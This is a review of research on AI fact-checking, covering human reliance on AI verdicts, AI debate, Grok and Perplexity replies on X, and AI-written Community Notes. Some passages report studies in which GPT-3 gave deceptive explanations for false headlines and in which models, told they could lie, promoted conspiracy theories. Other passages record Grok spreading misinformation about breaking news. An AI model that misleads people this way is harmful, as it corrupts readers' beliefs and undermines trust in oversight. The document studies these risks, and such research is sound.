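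The researchers then tried nine kinds of assistance on these hard sentences. Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved people's overall accuracy. Where the AI was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without them and 64.0% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to as much as 86% where the AI was right, but fell significantly below that of unaided people where it was wrong.

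The best arrangement used the AI's verdict on sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of people with quotations on the rest. This was right 91.3% of the time, more often than the AI or the people alone. Quotations had helped people at first, but in a later round with more practised participants, quotations made no significant difference, and the AI's full output made people less accurate than they were with no help.

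### Whether people open the sources

Evidence can't help people who don't read it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which people who had links to outside sources clicked on any of them only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own study, Warren and colleagues put two source documents on the same page as the verdict, one click away. Their 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking sites, each with an AI verdict and a percentage showing how certain the AI was. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw neither. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

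| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

The groups did not differ significantly. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the documents made up for the lack of an explanation and may prevent explanations from causing over-reliance. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. The share was 83% among those without an explanation and 55% to 57% among those with one, so people seem to read less when they are given a written explanation.

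The study can't show how much the documents helped, because every group had them. Participants were also paid, and someone scrolling through a news feed may be less diligent. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, which some participants said made the documents hard to trust. Some treated statistics as a sign of a reliable source, so a false document with plenty of figures could presumably have fooled them.

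### Saying that the AI is unsure

Warren and colleagues had expected explanations of uncertainty to work better than explanations of the verdict, because they would point out where the evidence conflicted. They fell short partly because of their quality. In one example, the AI assessed the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build, and was 31% certain that the claim was false. It quoted a headline denying that a professor had said this as evidence against the claim, then quoted a few words from the same headline as evidence for it. Some participants described such explanations as contradictory or confusing.

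People used the verdict 63% of the time when the AI's displayed certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was below. This did not make them more accurate in this experiment, because the researchers had balanced right and wrong verdicts across the two certainty levels. It would have helped with a well-calibrated system. Simple wording may also be enough, since earlier studies found that starting an answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced over-reliance.

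### Arguments for both sides

Researchers who study how people could supervise very capable AI have proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right. They hope that a false position will be harder to defend, because the opponent can point out its flaws.

A single round of argument has given mixed results. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read arguments for both sides were right 56% of the time when ChatGPT's own verdict was wrong, compared with 35% for those who read only its explanation. But when ChatGPT was right, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 87% for the explanation group, and overall they did no better than people who read the passages. In about a quarter of their comments on their decisions, participants said both arguments had pointed to the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes couldn't argue for the wrong side,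 which was a useful clue, but a more capable model might give fewer such clues. Jain and colleagues found that showing two opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed.

A related method is to show people the AI's two most likely answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) uses it on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's top answer was right, and by a statistically non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The method could narrow down PolitiFact's six labels, but it would be useless for a true-or-false verdict, which has only two possible answers.

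Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested a longer debate. They recruited 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones, and asked them to assess factual claims about the disease, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical masks. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either one. In others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one side, the correct one about half the time. The last two columns below combine the paper's figures for advisers who agreed and disagreed with the judge's first answer.

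| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser | After a right adviser | After a wrong adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% | 86% | 29% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% | 82% | 47% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% | 84% | 37% |

Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after a debate than after advice from a single adviser. For sceptical judges, the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, but the gap was larger for mainstream judges because wrong advisers misled them more. Perhaps people who doubt official advice are also harder for a confident AI to mislead, although the sceptics followed correct advisers nearly as well as mainstream judges did.

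Debate also made judges' confidence more informative. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a single adviser. The single-adviser score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering "50%".

Rahman and colleagues then replaced the people with AI judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as the human judges' 70.1%. When it played a person with a participant's background and beliefs, its accuracy rose to 78.5% if the debaters were told about the role and 77.3% if they weren't. It isn't obvious why playing someone with firm views on COVID-19 would make a model more accurate. GPT-4o may also have been able to judge many of the claims correctly without a debate, in which case its score is weaker evidence about whether debate exposes falsehoods.

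No group of judges read the sources without a debate, so the experiment doesn't show that debate is better than evidence alone.

### How accurate a single AI has to be

A single adviser that is wrong half the time is a reasonable stand-in for an AI that might deceive people, but a harsh one for a chatbot that is usually right. The results can be used to estimate how accurate an AI must be before reading its reasons is better than the alternative. Let *a* be the share of claims the AI gets right. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the explanation and the passages would lead to equal accuracy when:

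87*a* + 35(1 − *a*) = 79*a* + 54(1 − *a*)

The solution is *a* = 19/27, or about 70%. The same calculation for the other two experiments gives similar answers:

| Experiment | Alternative to the AI's reasons | AI accuracy at which they tie |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Ten passages | 70% |
| Irons and colleagues | Three extracts | 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 70% |

The close match is partly luck, since the tasks were different and the samples were small. Like the break-even estimates for bare verdicts, the calculation assumes that people's responses don't depend on the AI's accuracy. Still, it suggests that for an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would make fewer mistakes overall if they read its reasons, even though they would catch fewer of its errors.

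The best thing to show readers may therefore depend on the claim. Jain and colleagues found that quotations helped on sentences where their AI was right only 60.5% of the time, well below the break-even point. Si and colleagues suggest showing an explanation when it is likely to be right and the source passages when it is likely to be wrong. A chatbot could do this only if it were less confident about the claims it gets wrong.

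### Persuasive reasons for false conclusions

The operator of an AI system could also deliberately make it mislead people. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 Americans rate headlines or trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after feedback from GPT-3. Wrong labels without reasons lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points and raised belief in false ones by 0.71. Adding a deceptive explanation lowered belief in true headlines by a further 0.72 points and raised belief in false ones by a further 0.32. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 supported it by describing a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh.

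People were less likely to believe a false headline when the explanation given for it wouldn't have proved it even if true. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking gave no significant protection. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, which Danry and colleagues attribute to novelty and emotion. A simpler possibility is that people who already lean towards the right answer have less room to move towards it. The trivia results also need some caution, because the paper gives "the black box in a plane is black" as an example of a true statement and labels as "deceptive" an explanation that correctly describes the box as bright orange.

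Accurate reasons can be just as persuasive. In a 2024 study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence in a conversation, and belief in the theory fell by an unusually large amount for this kind of research. To find out why, the same researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people (*Just the Facts*, 2026). The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was about as large when people knew the AI was trying to change their minds, and when its replies were half as long. But when the AI had to persuade people without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

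In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after a single message written for the participant, and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. A written fact-check might therefore achieve much of the effect of a conversation if it answered the reader's own reasons for believing the claim. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that AI dialogues also show promise against new theories, when less evidence is available. The dialogues took place soon after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

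AI arguments can persuade people even when the claims in them are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue either for or against it. In most of the experiments, the AI was allowed to lie. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. Participants rated its arguments as stronger when it was promoting the theory. One person's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the AI corrected its false claims.

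Newer models differed in whether they would promote a theory when told to. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

Some results suggest that truth has an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. People were also more careful about what they would post than about what they believed. After the AI argued against a theory, the share willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for a theory, that share rose by less than 9 points with every model.

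Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced the amount it could raise belief in conspiracy theories to 4.6 points, while it could still lower belief by 11.0 points. Some of the remaining increase came from true statements that GPT-4o had selected or stripped of context to suggest a false conclusion. Links to sources would do little to protect readers from this, since the sources would confirm each statement. Readers would need the facts that the AI had left out, and an opposing debater would at least have a reason to supply them.

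## What Grok and Perplexity do when users on X ask for a fact-check

A user on X who doubts a post can reply with "@grok is this true?", and xAI's chatbot Grok posts its answer underneath. Perplexity has an account that works the same way. Anyone who opens the thread can read the answer, including the person who wrote the post. Users choose which claims to check, whereas in most experiments on AI fact-checks, researchers choose the claims and pay people to read the verdicts.

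In early 2026, Grok took a median of 59 seconds to reply to a fact-checking request, according to Wack and Warren. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found in *Grok in the Wild* that it replied to about 62% of the posts that tagged it between August and November 2025, when X set tighter limits for users who didn't pay.

### What people ask and who sees the answer

Most requests to Grok are not fact-checks. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) used an AI model to sort 169,137 requests from the first 12 weeks after X introduced the feature in March 2025. It found that 17.8% asked Grok to verify something, 36.6% asked for other information, such as who was in a picture, 12.5% tried to draw Grok into a debate, and 9.9% were jokes. Mei and colleagues put the share of fact-checks at 21.7% later in the year, while another study of English-language requests put it at 7.6%. The researchers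 probably defined fact-checks differently. For example, Bobek and colleagues count "Who is right?" as debate, although answering it often means judging a claim.

Some of the questions users ask have no correct answer. In *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of conversations with Grok, one user asked Grok which of three Nigerian politicians it would choose. The paper argues that users treat Grok's answers as authoritative because they see it as neutral, which is plausible but hard to establish from posts alone.

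Few people see a typical answer. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Mei and colleagues found that half of replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. A Community Note, by contrast, appears directly below a post for everyone who sees it. If Grok correctly calls a popular post false, most of the post's readers won't see Grok's answer, and its wrong answers reach similarly few people. These figures are medians, though, and an answer under a very popular post may reach many more people.

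Users make many requests, although most don't ask often. In the first months, 77% of the users in the sample tagged Grok only once. Wack and Warren collected a random tenth of the replies in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true". Their 47,899 requests imply a total of about 8,100 a day for those phrases alone.

### Republicans ask Grok and Democrats ask Perplexity

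In the largest study of these requests, *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tried to collect every English-language fact-checking request to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of people who asked Perplexity. Both bots are on X, so the platform's political make-up can't explain this difference.

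People may be choosing the bot they expect to agree with them, as most liberals and conservatives did when He and colleagues let them pick one. Grok also has a political reputation because xAI set out to make it "not woke".

Grok and Perplexity were both more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. Renault and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers and crowds have produced the same pattern. Users of both parties were also more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, which means many Republicans were asking about their own side. Some may have doubted the post, and others may have wanted Grok to defend it.

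As with PolitiFact's archive, we can't tell from these ratings whether the fact-checker is biased, because Republicans' posts may have been less accurate, or users may have chosen their more dubious posts to check. Grok and Perplexity lean the same way, so a quirk of one company's model is a less likely explanation, but both may rely on the same news sources.

A user's choice of bot matters because Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 13.6% of these posts, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false, so a Republican who asked Grok and a Democrat who asked Perplexity would get contradictory answers. At least one of those answers must be wrong, unless the bots were judging different claims in the same post. Posts that lead people to ask both bots may be more contested than most, so the bots might contradict each other less often on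 other posts.

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans to see whether the bots' fact-checks change what people believe. The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks did in earlier studies. But participants' responses split along party lines when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, which did not happen when they knew it came from Perplexity.

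Users on X can see which bot is answering, so the relevant results are those with the bots' names shown. These results weaken the case for AI as a neutral judge. Experiments showing that people accept unwelcome corrections from AI, such as those by Chung and colleagues and by He and colleagues, used AI with no famous brand or owner. People may stop accepting corrections that go against their side once they know whose AI made them.

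### How often the bots agree with fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues have revised their paper several times. The February 2026 version reported that Grok did significantly worse than human fact-checkers. A September version, which Wack and Warren cite, reports almost no gap. It has a larger sample, two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*.

| | February 2026 | September 2026 |
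|---|---|---|
| Requests to both bots | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

The fact-checkers agreed with each other more often than Grok agreed with them, but the gap shrank from 9.5 percentage points on the original 100 posts to 1.4 on the larger set of 188. More than half of that change came from the fact-checkers agreeing with each other less often on the larger set. If the 188 posts include the original 100, the fact-checkers agreed with each other about 54% of the time on the 88 new ones, while Grok agreed with them about 62% of the time. With samples this small, a few dozen unusual posts can change the conclusion.

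Agreement of 58% doesn't mean that Grok was wrong 42% of the time, because the fact-checkers make mistakes too. They could rate a post true, false or uncertain. Suppose that one of these labels is correct for each post, that each fact-checker picks it with probability *r*, and that their errors are independent and fall equally on the other two labels. Two fact-checkers would then agree with probability:

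*r*² + (1 − *r*)² / 2

To match the September figure of 59.3%, *r* has to be about 75%. By the same reasoning, Grok would be right about 73% of the time. The February figures would give 79% for the fact-checkers and 65% for Grok. The true accuracy rates are uncertain because people and machines tend to get the same hard posts wrong, but the September figures suggest Grok is about as accurate as a single hired fact-checker. That is a lower standard than a published fact-check, on which a reporter may spend a day.

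Perplexity's bot agreed with the fact-checkers 57.7% of the time in the February version. The versions of Grok that developers use through an API did better than the Grok bot on X, and their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. The public bot may therefore be less accurate than the models xAI sells. But the API versions probably also had the benefit of hindsight, while the bot had to answer when a story was still new.

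The bots also sometimes disagree with Community Notes. Glauser reports that in the first version of the paper, from December 2025, the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. Some of these conflicts are not errors, because a post can be misleading without being false. Wack and Warren had an AI model read 171 notes that X displayed on posts Grok had judged true. The model found that 57% of the notes called the post's central claim false, while 37% did not dispute that claim but objected to the framing, missing context, outdated information or a lesser detail. One note in the second group began by acknowledging that "the core story is true".

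Grok is least reliable when news is breaking. The journalist Alexios Mantzarlis writes in *Who gets Grokked the most?* (2026) that Grok confidently spread misinformation about the Bondi Beach attack and American strikes on Iran, and that X's head of product had publicly corrected it. He advises against trusting a single answer about a fast-moving story, but thinks Grok may be right more often than wrong overall.

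Both judgements could be correct. Images and video accounted for most of the errors that Full Fact listed, but Wack and Warren found that only 5% of the requests Grok answered were about whether an image or video was authentic, while about 90% disputed a stated fact. The 5% may understate how often authenticity matters, since a question about whether a missile hit an airport can also depend on whether the video of it is real.

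### When Grok confirms a post

When readers doubt a post, Grok often tells them it is true. Wack and Warren found that, of the posts it answered about, Grok judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and gave no ruling on the other 2.1%. Of the clear verdicts (true or false), 51.4% were "true". The share was similar for posts about politics and government, at 52.0%.

Confirming true claims matters because people can be misinformed by doubting something true as well as by believing something false. Someone who wrongly doubts an accurate report about a new voting rule can be harmed as much as someone who believes a false one. Wack and Warren cite a review of 67 experimental articles which found that people were worse at recognising true news than false news. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, human fact-checks helped mostly by raising belief in true headlines.

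Professional fact-checkers rarely rate claims true. Wack and Warren examined about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations and found that only 8% were "true". The exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from readers and rated 74% of claims true. The low share elsewhere therefore seems to come largely from how fact-checkers choose claims.

Community Notes don't fill this gap, because X won't display a note that says a post is accurate. Volunteers still wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the sample. Of the ratings other volunteers gave these notes, 61% were "helpful", compared with 50% for notes calling a post misleading. According to its documentation, X plans to make these notes eligible for display.

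The 51.4% figure depends on Grok being right, but some errors would nearly cancel out. If Grok misjudged 20% of true posts and 20% of false ones, the real share of true posts would be about 52%. Uneven errors would matter more. If Grok rejected 25% of true posts and accepted 10% of false ones, the real share would be about 64%. If it rejected 10% of true posts and accepted 25% of false ones, the share would be about 41%, still far above the 8% of claims rated true among those professional fact-checkers publish.

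To partly check Grok's verdicts, Wack and Warren asked a Perplexity model with web search to judge 600 cases. Excluding those it found mixed or couldn't resolve, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Counted by request rather than by post, 46.9% of Grok's clear verdicts were "true". Treating Perplexity as correct would raise that share to 50.2%, though the two systems may make the same mistakes. Applied to Grok's usual mix of verdicts, the agreement rates imply that the systems flatly contradict each other on about 12% of posts, close to the 13.6% that Renault and colleagues found in their earlier comparison of the two bots on X.

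Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. In experiments, people caught AI errors more easily when they could compare the answer with a source, but readers of most Grok answers would have to find one themselves.

Asking again can also reveal errors. Grok gave both a "true" and a "false" verdict on 233 of the posts. That is 1.2% of the posts that received a clear verdict, but most posts in that group received only one. The published totals imply that at most 4,530 posts received two or more clear verdicts, so Grok contradicted itself on at least 5% of those.

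For most of the posts, X displayed no other verdict. Volunteers had written notes on 15.6% of them, but when Wack and Warren collected the data, X was displaying notes on only 3.3% of all the posts and 7.0% of those Grok had judged false. Half of the displayed notes had first appeared more than 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post, by which time many readers would already have seen the post without a note.

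### Whether Grok drove volunteers away

If people can get an answer from Grok in a minute, they may stop asking volunteers for Community Notes, and the volunteers may stop writing them. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou tried to measure this effect in a working paper described by Indicator, a publication about digital deception. They used data from the three months before Grok's arrival to project how participation would have continued without it. In the three months afterwards, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly.

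Renault and colleagues saw a similar fall in Community Notes. They suspect that AI is partly replacing the notes, but say their data don't show that Grok caused the fall.

The timing suggests that Grok may have reduced note-writing, but three months is a short period for projecting a trend. The months before Grok arrived in March 2025 included a change of American president, and political arguments on X may have been unusually intense. Note-writing could then have fallen as the news calmed down, even without Grok. A comparison group is also hard to find, because Grok became available across X rather than to a random selection of users.

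Community Notes was already losing volunteers. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) measured how many new authors were still writing notes a year after they started. They later updated the study with data to June 2026.

| Authors' first note | Still writing a year later | When researchers measured this |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 46% | First half of 2024 |
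| Second half of 2023 | 40% | Second half of 2024 |
| First half of 2024 | 34% | First half of 2025 |
| Second half of 2024 | 31% | Second half of 2025 |

The share fell by six points before Grok arrived, six more in the half-year when it arrived, and three after that. The decline would probably have sped up if Grok had driven many volunteers away. The share of notes that X displayed had also been falling since May 2024. These figures don't rule out an effect on experienced authors or on how many notes each person writes.

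Bobek and colleagues also tested whether people ask Grok instead of using Community Notes, by comparing individual posts. The number of questions a post drew to Grok had no significant relationship with requests for notes or with notes that volunteers rated helpful. If Grok were replacing Community Notes, posts with more questions should have drawn fewer requests. Posts that people asked Grok to verify were also more likely to receive a note than other posts in the sample. They conclude that the two systems run in parallel. But doubtful posts attract both questions to Grok and requests for notes, which could hide some replacement, and a comparison between posts would miss volunteers who gave up on Community Notes altogether.

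The yearly totals are harder to interpret because AI programs now write notes too. In Wack and Warren's data, people wrote about 1,046,000 notes in 2024 and 810,000 in 2025, a fall of 23%. There were already 877,000 in the first nine months of 2026. According to Indicator, AI programs wrote about 11% of the notes rated helpful in December 2025 and 18% in early January. By May, it was reporting that eight bots wrote half of X's Community Notes. The rise in the total therefore doesn't show that volunteers have returned. AI writers can't explain the decline that Zhou and Hou found, because they began writing notes after the three months that study covered.

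Grok's effect on requests for notes is the easiest to believe, since asking Grok is a direct substitute for asking a volunteer. Its effect on note-writing is less certain. Since 2024, 7.5% of note writers have written half of all helpful notes, so output depends heavily on a few thousand committed people, and nobody has shown that they stopped because of Grok. Interruptions to Grok's service could test this better. Mei and colleagues mention that xAI has temporarily disabled the model or some of its features after public backlash. If Grok replaces Community Notes, requests for notes should rise when it is unavailable and fall when it returns.

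## AI-written Community Notes that people must approve

Under Community Notes, an AI program can write a correction to a post on X, but X displays it below the post only if enough volunteers with different viewpoints rate it helpful. Grok's replies to users on X need no one's approval. Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on Community Notes at X, argued for the Community Notes arrangement in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They argued that people trust notes because of who rates them, not who writes them, so AI could do much of the writing as long as only people did the rating.

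### How ratings decide whether a note appears

Volunteers rate each proposed note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the rating algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explained how the algorithm turns these ratings into a decision. (Birdwatch was the original name of Community Notes.) It models every rating as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

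The overall mean, *μ*, reflects how readily raters call notes helpful. The rater term, *i*ᵤ, is how generous this rater is compared with others. The viewpoints of the rater and the note, *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, are each a positive or negative number, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note term, *i*ₙ, is the approval that neither generosity nor a shared viewpoint explains. X displays a note if this term is at least 0.40 and the note passes some further tests.

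The algorithm uses only the ratings, with no data on anyone's politics. It finds the values that bring its predictions closest to those ratings, while penalising large values. The penalty is five times heavier on the mean, rater and note terms than on the viewpoints, so if a shared viewpoint could explain a note's popularity, the algorithm mostly attributes that popularity to the viewpoint.

Suppose that left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1, that all are equally generous, and that the overall mean is 0.2. Three notes receive these ratings:

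| Left-wing raters who say "helpful" | Right-wing raters who say "helpful" | Overall approval | Note's viewpoint | Note term | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90% | 0 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.30 | No |
| No ratings | 90 of 90 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.13 | No |

When both sides have rated a note, the model has to match the average rating from the left, *L*, and from the right, *R*. Leaving the penalties aside:

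0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = *L*

0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = *R*

Adding the equations gives *i*ₙ = (*L* + *R*)/2 − 0.2. The result doesn't depend on the size of each group, so ten critics on the left fully offset 90 admirers on the right. If only the right has rated the note, the only equation is *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0.8, which many pairs of values satisfy. The system then uses the pair with the smallest total penalty, in which the viewpoint term is five times the note term. An earlier version of the system displayed any note that at least 84% of raters called helpful, so all three notes would have been displayed.

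The penalty also keeps the note term low for notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it has the same effect as adding about nine ratings that show no helpfulness. If *r* is the average approval left after subtracting the other terms, a note with *k* ratings gets a note term of about *r* × *k*/(*k* + 9). For the first note in the table, *r* is 0.7, so it would need 12 ratings to reach 0.40. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model that can display notes with fewer ratings.

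### The rules for AI writers

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new AI writer has to pass three tests on its 50 most recent notes, but none of the tests checks whether the notes are true. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and a classifier must rate at least 98% as free of harassment and abuse. The third test uses another model to predict whether raters will think the notes address the post's claim without adding opinion.

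After that, a writer's daily allowance depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes that raters approve minus the share they reject. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit the maximum of 500. X supplies the posts, drawing on users' requests for notes and on replies such as "@grok is this true?". AI writers can submit only notes that call a post misleading, which fits X's practice of not displaying notes that confirm a post is accurate. Raters see a label identifying the note as AI-written.

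The programme grew quickly. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that one AI writer, which X named Zesty Walnut Grackle, published 1,143 notes in its first eleven weeks. The Columbia Journalism Review reported an early count in which eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day, compared with the half that Indicator reported in May 2026.

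### A field test on the same posts

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether to write a note and drafted it. It skipped about 36% of posts, mostly because it predicted that people wouldn't find them misleading. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on about half of those same posts. Altogether, 42,521 volunteers gave 108,169 ratings.

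X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. This comparison is unfair to the AI, because X gave it a post only after enough users had flagged the post, whereas people could write at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and the algorithm holds down notes with few ratings. The gap mostly disappears in fairer comparisons:

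| Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| AI and human notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

Li and Bakker relied mainly on two other analyses. In the first, they modelled each rating separately, allowing for the rater's viewpoint and for differences between raters and between notes. Among raters in the political centre, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes on the scale from 0 to 1. In the second, they kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, then ran X's algorithm again. The average note term was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human ones, a small but statistically significant difference.

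AI notes had the largest advantage over human notes among neutral raters, who called AI notes helpful 90% of the time and human notes 77%. The figures were 80% and 68% for left-leaning raters, and 73% and 67% for right-leaning ones. AI notes did particularly well on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. They had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. The system had no specialised tools for detecting fakes, and other chatbots have often failed to detect them too.

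The size of the AI notes' advantage depends on the comparison. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% of cases and the human note in 13.2%. When Li and Bakker compared the notes by their scores on X and gave every post equal weight, the AI note scored higher 46% of the time, which is not clearly different from half. Raters seem to like these AI notes about as much as human ones, and perhaps slightly more.

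The human notes may not have been entirely human either. Among the links in them, 2.6% of notes cited Grok.

### What happened across X

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covered all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026 and found the opposite raw gap. X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes overall, and 15.8% and 5.7% on political subjects. R Street, an American think tank, concludes that AI notes are better, but this comparison is unfair to people. They write notes on any post they like, including obscure ones and cryptocurrency spam, while AI writers start from posts that other users have already questioned. Human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's test succeeded twice as often as human notes across X.

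X's own figures are even more favourable. Miller and colleagues report that the total number of human and AI notes displayed each day grew by 86% between 1 September 2025 and 20 September 2026. In June 2026, X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human notes, which Miller and colleagues take as evidence that AI adds to what people do.

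AI writers probably caused much of the growth, but the second scoring model arrived during the same year and lets X display notes that would once have waited for more ratings. Some AI notes may also have replaced human ones. X displayed 1.86 times as many notes in September as it did just before AI writers arrived. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them, as it did in June, people wrote at most 48%, or about 89% of the earlier total. However, volunteers were already writing less after Grok's launch.

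Miller and colleagues also suggest that some posts have only an AI note because people saw the note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. This is surely true of some of these posts, but a post can also lack a human note because no volunteer was interested in it, and the data don't show which reason applies.

### Notes that Grok drafts and volunteers revise

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which give people a larger part in the writing. When an experienced volunteer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Other volunteers rate it and can suggest changes, and the system decides whether to produce a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions up to 5 May, on 10,600 posts.

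About 40% of suggestions challenged a claim, 21% were about whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context. Nearly 5% objected to using AI at all. Grok adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised its sources, the highest rate for any type, but only 4% of objections to AI and 1% of moral judgements. Final versions scored higher than first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. The extra revisions may not have caused the greater improvement, since notes that attract more interest may also attract better suggestions.

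Even so, X displayed only 1.8% of collaborative notes under posts, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes in the same period. The main problem seems to be a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, and a note generally needs about ten ratings before X displays it. X treats each new version as a new note, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. A volunteer's correction can therefore improve a note but delay its approval.

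Of the posts that received collaborative notes, 76.5% had no other human or AI note. De and colleagues see this as a useful complement to the older system, though these posts may also be harder to check or less interesting to raters.

### What approval proves

Rejection is weak evidence that a note is false, because volunteers rate whether a note is helpful, and an accurate note can be unhelpful. R Street looked at AI notes that raters had rejected and found that they were often correct but beside the point. One accurately explained where a meme character came from, under a post that was only making a joke. In Li and Bakker's test, critical raters were more likely to say that a note wasn't needed when it was written by AI (37%) than when it was written by a human (26%). An accurate note can also fail because one side dislikes what it says.

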